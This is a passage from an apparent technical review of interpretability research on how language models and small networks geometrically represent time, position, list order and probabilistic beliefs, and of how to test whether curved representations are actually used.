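Bhatia and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. A model with more or better training data could have both a cleaner time axis and better answers, without using the axis to produce them. Some of the variation in accuracy may have little to do with time. Qwen 3 14B averaged 17% and the much smaller Qwen 3 4B averaged 42%, which may reflect how well each answers without intermediate reasoning. As with the character counts, a high R² does not distinguish a line from a curve. The researchers did not change the time axis or train a dictionary on it.

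### Two timers in one activation

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. One timer counts the sentences since the last language switch, and the other counts the sentences since the last topic switch. They read the activation at the end of each sentence from the middle layer of each of ten models, and kept only the timer values 0, 1 and 2.

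For each timer, they averaged the activations at each of its three values. They used the plane through these three points as their estimate of where the model represents the timer. They then trained linear probes in several conditions. The table shows average accuracy, where guessing would score 33%.

| Activation available to the probe | Language timer | Topic timer |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 90% | 49% |
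| Only the timer's own plane | 77% | 44% |
| Only the other timer's plane | 50% | 38% |
| All except the timer's own plane | 43% | 40% |
| All except the other timer's plane | 89% | 48% |

The second and third rows show what each plane contains. The topic plane carries a little information about the language timer. Probes limited to it reached 50%, compared with 44% for planes fitted to shuffled labels, though the shuffled plane did better in one of the ten models. The two planes are also partly aligned, with the smallest angle between them averaging 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes.

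The last two rows show how much signal remains after removing a plane. Although the topic plane contains some information about the language timer, removing it has almost no effect on that timer's signal, because a retrained probe can find the same information elsewhere. Removing a timer's own plane does much more damage, but still leaves about a sixth of the above-chance signal for language and over two-fifths for topic.

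The researchers also moved activations from one timer value's average towards another's. A probe then read the new value 94% of the time, compared with 7% after a random push of the same size. A model's prediction of whether English or German came next depended on the switching schedule, even when the time since the last switch was the same. However, moving the language timer from 1 to 2 changed this prediction no more consistently than an equal push along the topic timer. The difference between the two pushes was positive in five models and negative in the other five.

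The experiment tested only one kind of push, at one token and one layer. The models may compute the schedule by attending to earlier sentences, and then changing the last activation would have little effect. Still, the experiment shows that changing a probe's output is weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads.

With longer schedules, the timers took up to 51 values, but about four dimensions still captured 90% of the variance in the averages. Removing a timer's own subspace still lowered its probe's performance by about 85%, while removing the other timer's subspace lowered it by 5%, up from 0.2%. Zhang and Marin-Llobet did not try a sparse dictionary, so we don't know whether one would give each timer its own features or mix the two.

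### Positions on a grid

The best evidence on space comes from a toy world in which researchers know exactly what information good prediction requires. Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walker on a square grid. The walker takes 20 steps and must finish at a set place. In one version it returns to its starting point, in another it ends at one of two points, and in a third it must avoid obstacles. The networks see up to eight steps. An ideal prediction depends only on the walker's position (x, y) and the number of steps so far, t.

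After the first attention layer, the activation is almost entirely a function of x/t, y/t and log t. The researchers showed this by running the probe in reverse, predicting the whole activation from these three numbers with an R² of 0.86 to 0.99. An ordinary probe, which predicts the numbers from the activation, would have shown only that they are present, not that the activation contains little else.

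They could also explain where the coordinates come from. The attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the moves so far, and each move contributes an arrow, with left opposite right and up opposite down. If the walker goes right, right and up, the average arrow is (2/3, 1/3), which is the position (2, 1) divided by t = 3. This is why x/t appears instead of x. The head also averages a code for each place in the sequence, and that average gives t.

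This map is nearly the same in all three versions of the world. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and size, the well-trained networks scored 0.95 to 0.97 against one another. The MLP layer then reshapes the map for each version's task, and the similarity drops sharply. In the world with obstacles, the map separates three positions even though the next move has the same probabilities from each.

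Good prediction does not require such a clean map. The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks, an older design that reads one move at a time, and these predicted equally well. Probes could recover the coordinates from them, but the coordinates were mixed with a lot of other variation. The study did not train a dictionary, but it would be a good place to try one because the right answer is known.

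The representation a model learns also depends on its training data. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner (2025) trained GPT-2 models on paths through grids. The model trained on random walks developed coordinates, and by the middle layers it no longer relied on the earlier direction tokens. A model that first learned to produce shortest paths kept a strategy tied to the path, even after further training on random walks. The evidence for the coordinates comes from interventions on the network and doesn't show whether a sparse dictionary would find them.

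Large language models may not build a map when a prompt describes how things are related. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models short descriptions of family trees, age orderings and other relations. They found that the models mainly store the stated pairs separately and combine them when a question requires it. A map of ages would instead place three people on a single scale, where the model could compare any two by position.

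Qin and colleagues spliced activations from different prompts. In one experiment, the main prompt said that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. They replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about another family. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The splice changed the name but not the role, which suggests that the activation is roughly a sum of one vector for the name and one for the role. Such sums fit the linear picture behind sparse dictionaries fairly well. The test didn't use a dictionary, however, so whether an SAE would separate names from roles remains open.

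### The order of facts and sounds

To answer a question about a list, a model has to match each item with what the text says about it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark matching items, such as "square" and "green", with related vectors. These vectors lie in a continuous subspace, where the distance between two vectors reflects how well the model can tell them apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a low-dimensional subspace that encodes the order in which items appear. Changing an activation within this subspace changed which items the model matched.

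Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, looked at the question instead of the list. Suppose a prompt says that Petra eats the buckwheat and Freya eats the amaranth. Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changes when the question is about Freya instead of Petra, and averaged this change over many lists with different names and foods. Adding the average to the activation for a question about the first person in a new list should make the model answer with the second person's food.

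With lists of four facts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the predicted answer 84% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 36%. Random directions of equal length almost never produced that answer. The vector therefore encodes position in the list partly independently of the content, though much less reliably in Llama.

The position refers to the order of facts, not names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the activation was closer to the usual activation for the second fact than to the usual activation for the third fact.

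In longer lists, the positions form a chain with shrinking gaps, so later facts crowd together. Zhou argues that crowding makes a position harder to reach, because a small error can land on a neighbour. Consistent with this, a position's distance from its nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the variation in how often the vector worked, after allowing for differences between models. The first fact, which is farthest from its nearest neighbour, was the easiest to select. Zhou did not train a dictionary, so nobody knows whether one would have a feature for each position.

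Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, found a similar code for time in three models that answer questions about recordings. They mixed single sounds, such as footsteps, into 30-second recordings and asked the models whether the sound was there. They took the activations on the sound's name, subtracted the average for that kind of sound, and averaged the results for each 2.5-second stretch. These averages trace a curve from early to late, and two dimensions account for 84% to 87% of their variance. In natural recordings of varying length, relative position in the recording fitted the curve better than time in seconds.

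The researchers then pushed activations towards one end of the curve while the model judged whether one sound came before or after another. When the push was towards the opposite of its original answer, the model changed its answer in 71% to 84% of cases. The same pushes did not consistently shift the model's estimates of when a sound started. In one model, pushing towards the beginning mostly reset the estimate to zero.

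Precision may explain the difference. Even a non-linear probe could read a sound's time from these activations only to within about 3.5 to 4 seconds, while two of the models gave starting times that were off by about 2 seconds on average. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different recordings, but it suggests that the models get exact times from somewhere other than these activations. Primus and Widmer didn't use a sparse dictionary, so it would take a separate test to find out what one misses. A dictionary with only "early" and "late" features might describe the before-and-after judgement adequately.

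## Beliefs held as positions on a surface

The first lines of a text may fit both a news report and a parody, and a good predictor has to allow for both until later words show which it is. Researchers call a probability distribution over such hidden causes a belief. The term does not imply conviction or consciousness. A belief is a list of numbers that add up to 1, so a network can encode it as a position in activation space. Unlike a date or a character count, it also represents uncertainty and can change with every token.

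### A belief as a point in a triangle

Most of this research uses small networks and artificial sources, for which researchers can calculate the ideal belief exactly. The usual source is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. A standard example, Mess3, has three states, each with a matching token, A, B or C. With the settings in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.075.

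An observer who sees only the letters can assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete ignorance. When a letter x arrives, Bayes' rule moves the point from **b** to **b**′:

$$b'_j=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ᵢⱼ is the probability that a source in state i moves to state j and emits x. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

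| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, A, B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

The calculation for the third row starts by allowing for a move between states, which changes the probabilities after A to 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. The letter B multiplies these by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, giving 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009. Dividing each by their sum gives the belief in the table. After a single A, the letter B makes state B the most probable, but after two As it does not. The effect of a letter therefore depends on where the point was before.

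### Finding the triangle in a network

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3. They calculated the ideal belief for every input sequence and fitted a linear regression from the final 64-dimensional residual stream to these beliefs. In theory, the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal inside the triangle. The activations formed the same fractal when projected onto the plane given by the regression.

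A regression with 64 inputs might produce a striking picture by chance, so the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence. The regression then placed every point near the centre. With the correct pairings, a regression fitted to 20% of the data still produced the fractal in the other 80%. The regression error also fell as the model trained.

The network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. Suppose a source repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who knows that the random bit is next gives 0 and 1 equal odds, and so does an observer who knows nothing, but only the first can predict the two tokens after it. Shai and colleagues tested a source where many different beliefs give the same next-token odds. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Distances between the network's representations followed distances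 between ideal beliefs (R² of 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (0.31). They had to combine activations from all the layers, because the last layer alone did not hold the full pattern.

A good regression doesn't always show that training produced the representation. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states. A linear probe read the beliefs well from the trained networks and almost as well from untrained ones. A probe given only the last four tokens did as well or better, so on these sources the belief depends mostly on recent tokens, which even an untrained network passes along.

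Training makes a clear difference on harder sources. In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai drew each sequence from one of two Mess3 sources with different settings. The observer has to infer both the active source and its state. The belief consists of two triangles, each scaled by the probability of its source, so one grows and the other shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates. A linear map recovered these beliefs from the trained network with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained one.

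### Beliefs that factor into parts

If a network tracks several hidden causes at once, the number of dimensions needed for a single joint belief grows quickly. Five causes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief over them needs 242 dimensions. But if the causes remain independent given the tokens, the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Five triangles, one for each cause, can then represent the same information in 10 dimensions.

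Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained a transformer on a source of this kind. Each token was an arbitrary number from 0 to 431 that stood for a combination of outputs from five hidden processes, so the token itself didn't show the separate outputs. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas representing the joint belief would have required 135. The activations represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

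The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the five parts depend on one another, so representing them as separate triangles loses information. The networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training. They continued to do so when there was little noise, but later used more dimensions when there was more noise, which improved their predictions. This is good evidence that small transformers tend to represent the parts separately even when doing so makes their predictions somewhat less accurate.

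These results come from reading activations, but Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, also changed them. They used two artificial agents, each of which responds to the other's output, and found the network's belief about each agent in a separate subspace (R² of at least 0.992). When they replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence and left the other agent's subspace unchanged, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new pair of beliefs. Later computation therefore uses these positions, at least for this pair of agents. The method did not work well for every process they tried.

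### How Llama represents a mean and a spread

Nobody can list the hidden causes of ordinary text, so in *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task whose hidden causes they could set. They gave the pretrained language model Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and standard deviation. Llama has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so the probability it assigns to each number can be read directly from its output. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the true distribution.

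Activations near the end of the network traced a smooth curve as the mean of the list varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100. They traced another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first, as the spread varied from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each combination of mean and spread has its own point, and together the points form a curved surface.

This surface is not the sum of the two curves. The researchers tried to predict the point for a new combination by adding the shift for its mean to the shift for its spread, but the predictions missed the actual points. A dictionary with one set of features fitted to the mean curve and another fitted to the spread curve would make the same error unless it also had features for particular combinations.

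The spread here is the width of Llama's predicted distribution for the next number. Even if the mean were known to be 500, the numbers would still vary around it. Llama's output combines this variation with uncertainty about the mean itself, so the surface describes its prediction more directly than its confidence about the source.

After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the researchers changed the mean to 700 and kept the spread at 100. Llama's predicted mean soon reached 700. Its predicted spread jumped, then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Llama's activations moved from the region for 300, through a region of high uncertainty, to the region for 700.

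The researchers compared this path with that of an ideal observer who assumes the source never changes. By their formulas, this observer would expect a mean of only 336 and a spread of 152 after 100 of the new numbers. Llama adapted much faster. Its updating could still be rational, because an ideal observer who allowed for switches would also give less weight to old numbers. When the source kept alternating between the two means, Llama's later transitions became faster and more direct, as if it had begun to predict the switches.

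**Moving along the surface and off it.** The researchers tried to change Llama's predicted mean from 300 to 500 without affecting the spread. They first added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This straight step brought the mean to 500 but made the spread much too wide, so the prediction also became vaguer. When they instead followed the curve through the average activations, the spread stayed close to 100.

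Sarfati and colleagues trained nine linear probes for means between 300 and 700, rather than a sparse dictionary. Neighbouring probes pointed in similar directions, and a probe for two neighbouring means worked poorly on distant ones. The set therefore covers the curve much as tiling features would. Steering with a smooth blend of the probes preserved the spread between 300 and 500, but not over the whole range. Local detectors can thus support a fairly good intervention if someone knows their order.

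In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary-looking text while steering it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text represented the ideal belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, and only a little from learning which can follow which.

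The network's average activations for the eight directions also contained a ring. Of all 2,520 possible orders around the ring, the true one fitted best, although the ring accounted for only 38% of the variance in the averages. Jerpelea distinguishes this ring, which is an arrangement of the eight possible answers, from a belief, which is a position that moves as evidence arrives. The weekday circle in Llama is also an arrangement of answers, so finding it does not show how Llama would represent uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday.

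### What a sparse dictionary does with a belief

A sparse dictionary could easily represent a triangle of beliefs. It needs only one feature per corner, with a strength equal to the probability of that corner's state. A ReLU encoder can compute these strengths exactly, because each is a linear function of the activation. After the letters A, A and B, the three features would have strengths of 0.54, 0.42 and 0.04, and a reader could see the uncertainty at once.

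But as on the circle, an ℓ1 penalty or a tight TopK limit favours extra features, here for particular mixtures. If the corner directions are perpendicular and have length one, a single feature pointing at the centre can represent an even split with a strength of 0.58, while the three corner features need strengths that add up to 1. The texts that activate this central feature might have nothing in common except that they leave the question open, which would make the feature hard to label.

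Even the ideal three features describe only the position. Updating it takes one small matrix for each letter, followed by rescaling. A description using 30 regional features would need a separate entry for each region and letter, like the lookup table for last digits, and all 90 entries would still be approximate. A transformer may not apply the update one token at a time, because attention can read all the earlier tokens at once, but a list of regions would not explain how it computes the position that way either.

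Sparsity also suits the networks with five hidden processes poorly, because they have to maintain all five beliefs on every token. Shai and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that such beliefs may explain why some SAE features are active on a large share of tokens. They also argue that the beliefs contradict a premise behind SAEs, that concepts would all be perpendicular if there were enough dimensions. Within one triangle, directions overlap because the beliefs make similar predictions. For text from many sources, Ray and colleagues arrive at a sparse sum of multidimensional features, similar to the picture of Engels and colleagues, because only a few sources remain plausible after enough context.

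In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that had learned a source with five hidden processes. Levinson grouped features whose directions lay near a common subspace, then measured how well each group predicted the known ideal beliefs. In the best setting, each process matched a different group. R² was 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the three Mess3 processes, and 0.55 and 0.58 for the other two.

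Single features covered regions of belief. One was active near the top corner of each Mess3 triangle, and another near the base. Both also responded to beliefs about the other processes, so a label for either would have mixed several unrelated questions. The groups recovered much more than any label could, but choosing the best setting required knowing the right answers. Some of the missing accuracy may be due to the network itself, which had only partly learned its difficult task.

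*Markovian Circuit Tracing* sorted activations into four clusters and compared the movement between clusters with the source's true transition probabilities. Using an SAE made almost no difference on the easiest source and gave worse estimates on the two harder ones. These results are weak evidence about whether the dictionary preserved the triangle, because the study used one small, briefly trained SAE and tested for four separate states rather than a continuous belief.

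**A search in Gemma.** Levinson also applied the grouping method to a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B, without knowing which beliefs to look for. Thirteen groups of features appeared to form triangles or shapes with four corners. Features that merely tile a region can look the same, so Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted Gemma's next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature did. Five of the thirteen groups passed on at least one set of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

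The clearest candidate for a belief that Gemma uses has six features and seems to distinguish first, second and third person. When researchers steered Gemma towards a chosen corner, a second language model matched the resulting text to that corner's description 42% of the time. One of the random groups scored 36%, so this is weak causal evidence. The predictive test is also inconclusive, because several ordinary features that each carry different information could together outperform any one of them without representing a probability distribution. Ruling this out would require text for which researchers know the correct belief, and they lack such text both for grammatical person and for a model's belief about whether it is being tested.

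## Telling a shape the network uses from one that is only present

A network can contain a clear shape that plays no part in the calculation it seems suited to. For example, Llama represents the months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it adds months in base 10. Such shapes can come from the training text, so finding one is not evidence that the network uses it.

### Circles from word counts

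Prieto and colleagues had shown that a small autoencoder puts the months in a ring because of correlations between words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the ring's exact shape. They started with word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. These models have no layers that could add months or compare dates, so they cannot have formed the ring for that purpose.

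For each pair of words, the model learns from a score that is roughly

$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}$$

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ measure how common each word is. The score is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Training makes the dot product of two word vectors match their score as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

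In real text, the score for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Take some invented numbers. January scores 3 with itself, 2 with December and February, 1 with November and March, and so on down to −3 with July, and every other month has the same pattern around it. Because the table of scores looks the same from every month, the best vectors consist of waves that fit a whole number of times into the year. If C(k) is the score for months k apart, the variance along a wave that repeats n times a year is proportional to

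$$\lambda_n=\sum_{k=0}^{11}C(k)\cos(30^\circ nk)$$

This is 14.9 for n = 1, 2.0 for n = 3, 1.1 for n = 5 and zero for the other values up to 6. Each of the three waves is a cosine and sine pair. The yearly pair accounts for 83% of the variance, and plotting it puts the months on a perfect circle. The faster pairs add ripples in other dimensions.

Years do not form a cycle, so the same reasoning gives them an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. They also proved that a linear probe can recover a date or a location from a few of the slowest waves. Word statistics alone should therefore produce rippled curves and good probe scores for dates, whether or not a model does anything with dates.

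They then deleted the score for every pair of months from a table of 25,000 words. The months, excluding May, still formed a circle in the right order. Other words also contain information about the season, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

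This theory explains where a shape comes from, but not what later layers do with it. A language model could still learn to compute with a circle that arises from word statistics, and Karkada and colleagues believe that models often do.

### Ranking the evidence

A plot of a shape is the weakest evidence that the network uses it. Word embeddings produce the same circles, and the researcher chooses which two or three dimensions to show.

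A successful probe shows that a simple map can extract the information, but the parts of a network that hold information are not always the parts that act on it. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) trained probes on individual attention heads in seven language models to tell short-term from long-term prompts, and measured how much each head affected the output. When the prompts named the time scale, the ten heads with the best probes and the ten most influential heads never shared more than one head. A probe's direction can also be poor for steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference between the two groups' average activations, and that difference steered more strongly for the same side effects.

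If removing a subspace damages a behaviour, the behaviour depends on something in that subspace. Removal cannot reveal the shape, because it destroys a circle, a line and seven unrelated points equally. It may also remove other variables, and it may not damage the behaviour if the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Substituting one value for another is a more specific test, because the new value should produce a particular new output. Swapping character counts in Haiku and beliefs in small transformers produced the expected outputs, which shows that later layers read the value from that part of the activation. But a model with seven unrelated directions for the weekdays would also pass, because the test doesn't include points between the weekdays.

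Substitution can also show that a network ignores a curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers. The number activations lay on a curve, but swapping the part along a single straight direction was enough to control the answer. One attention head copies the first number, y₁, to the token of the second, y₂, where the useful part of the activation is

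$$f_1(y_1)\,\mathbf{v}_1+f_2(y_2)\,\mathbf{v}_2$$

Here **v**₁ and **v**₂ are nearly perpendicular, and f₁ and f₂ track the sizes of the numbers. Some neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine the results into one answer. This makes sense because comparison needs only the order of the numbers, which length along a line gives directly. A circle with period 10 would put 12 and 92 in the same place. Hindupur and colleagues tested only one model, mostly on two-digit numbers with different first digits. They expect addition to depend more on curves.

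Moving an activation step by step along a curve gives the best evidence about the shape itself, especially when compared with moving it along a straight path between the same endpoints. If later layers depend on the curve, the output should pass through the intermediate values in order along the curved path but not along the straight one.

### Right answers from unnatural states

Every intervention risks putting the network into a state that ordinary text never produces, where it may give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when researchers swap a subspace. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but later layers would respond if it changed.

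A researcher now replaces a singular prompt's component along the diagonal between these two coordinates with the component from a plural prompt. The singular prompt's activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This gives the second coordinate a value it never takes naturally, and the output may switch to a plural verb. The researcher appears to have found where the network stores number, but the network uses neither coordinate for that purpose.

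*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to tell the harmless cases from the harmful ones by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

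Checking how far a changed activation lies from natural ones did not reveal which successes relied on a planted pathway. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUC of at most 0.46 for picking out these successes, where guessing scores 0.5. The misleading activations were, if anything, closer to natural ones than the others were.

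Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream, in which they kept later neurons within their ranges on ordinary prompts with the same output and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test's AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

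The problem seems rare, at least in the form this test can detect. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the researchers had kept the search out of the subspace that normally carries the variable.

Subspaces found by training need the most care. In the "he" or "she" task with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search used those pathways, provided the pathways pushed single neurons out of range. Feucht and colleagues used this kind of search to study months, but their swaps between tasks make a hidden pathway an unlikely explanation.

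### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of curved and straight paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. At layer 28, near the end of the network, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.

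The two curves matched closely. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the same activations correlated at only 0.36 to 0.89.

The researchers then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line. At each step, they compared the output probabilities p with the nearest point q on the output curve, using

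$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Its total over the path measures how far the outputs differ from natural ones.

They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. If the activation curve matters, the search should bend the line towards that curve. The last two columns below give the R² for how well the resulting path and the original straight line matched the activation curve.

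| Task | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path | Match after search | Match of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows a straight path from Monday to Friday that puts some probability on words that are not weekdays.

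The totals make the weekday difference look larger than it is. Averaged over the 50 steps, the outputs overlap with natural ones by about 99% on the curve and 98% on the line, so outputs on the line can differ greatly from natural ones only over a short stretch. The averages for ages are 90% on the curve and 76% on the line, a substantial difference.

The comparison also isn't perfectly matched, because straight steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering replaced only 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. This should not matter for weekdays and letters, which have only 49 and 48 prompts, because all the variation between so few prompts fits into 64 dimensions. The mismatch could explain some of the difference for ages, which have 909 prompts.

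The backward search is better evidence, because it started from the straight line and still moved towards the curve. But these experiments show only how the last few layers turn a finished answer into words. Llama adds months around layer 18, so steering at layer 28 can succeed even if the addition never used the circle of months. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only outputs, not intermediate steps of a calculation.

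They extended the method to surfaces by giving Llama long random walks over a 5 × 5 grid of unrelated words. After fitting a curved sheet to the activations, they could change the predicted word's horizontal position on the grid with little effect on its vertical position, and vice versa. Only the prompt defines which words are neighbours, so the shape cannot come from how often the words occur together in the training text.

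### Between two points on a curve

The mountain-car model, which predicts pictures of a car rolling in a valley, is the clearest example of what happens on a straight path. Its image encoder turns each picture into 64 activations, which trace a nearly closed loop as the car moves from one end of the track to the other. The activations for the left-hand wall and the goal on the right are close together, although the two places are far apart.

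Straight-line distance is therefore almost useless as a guide to position. Its correlation with distance along the output curve was 0.06, compared with 0.996 for distance along the activation curve. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation between positions −0.4 and 0.4 on a track that runs from −1.2 to 0.6. The car moved smoothly when the activation followed the curve, but when the activation followed a straight line, the car became blurred or seemed to be in several places, then jumped to the end. On other straight lines, the car jumped to an unrelated place, which Goodfire attributes to the line crossing another part of the curve there.

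The pictures are better evidence than the correlations. The researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for this model from the distance between the activation and the average activation at each position, so a close match between the activation curve and the output curve is partly a result of the calculation. The decoder that draws the pictures is a trained part of the network, so its failures show that the network itself cannot handle the space between the points.

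### When straight and curved paths should differ

A straight line between two points on a curve is a chord, and the stretch of curve between them is an arc. On a circle of radius R, points separated by an angle θ (in radians) have

$$\text{arc}=R\theta,\qquad \text{chord}=2R\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2},\qquad \text{largest gap}=R\big(1-\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\big)$$

For a perfect weekday circle, this gives:

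| Days apart | Arc divided by chord | Largest gap, as a share of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.78 |

The straight path and the path along the circle almost coincide between neighbouring days. For days that are three apart, the midpoint of the straight path is close to the centre of the circle, where all seven days are about equally far away and later layers have little to distinguish them. When the angle θ between two points on a circle of radius R is small, the gap between the midpoints of the two paths is about Rθ²/8, so halving the angle cuts the gap to a quarter. Short straight pushes can therefore work well even on a strongly curved shape.

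*PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers the personality a language model adopts, uses the ratio of arc length to chord length to predict when a curved path will help. The ratio is a sensible first check, but it describes only the shape. If a curve bends in directions that later layers don't use, the ratio can be large even though the curved and straight paths have the same effect.

In November 2026, Gupta and Shenk compared steering along straight lines and along curves to change temporal horizon, which is how far into the future a prompt refers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 12B and four sizes of Qwen3. They fitted each curve through the average activations for ten phrases, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years", in otherwise identical sentences. Along the direction of a probe for short versus long horizons, these averages rose roughly with the logarithm of the time.

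Gupta and Shenk tested each model with prompts that named the time scale and prompts that only implied it, 14 cases in all. In nine cases, how far outputs departed from natural ones differed by no more than 0.0005 between the curve and the straight line at any depth. The curve did better in three cases, and the straight line did very slightly better in two. The only large difference, in favour of the curve, reached 0.248 for Gemma 2 2B with implied time scales. Gupta and Shenk conclude that the horizon is close to a straight line in activation space and that straight steering should be the default for it.

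Their own measurements don't support a nearly straight shape. In each third of each network, the arc was on average 3.3 to 6.2 times as long as the chord, compared with 1.57 for half a circle. Some of the winding may come from the wording, which alternates between phrases such as "next month" and "in six months".

A more likely explanation is the way they measured the output. They passed the changed activation through the remaining layers and applied a probe with only two answers, short and long. Nearly every mixture of two answers lies between the natural extremes, so neither path was likely to produce an unnatural one. A path that skipped from next week to the next century could score as well as one that passed through every stage. Even the Gemma exception may have little to do with curvature, because that model gave "long" a probability of 93% before any steering. The study is good evidence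 that steering along a straight line can switch these models between short and long horizons, but it does not test whether they can be moved reliably to a chosen number of years.

### Tests for a claim of use

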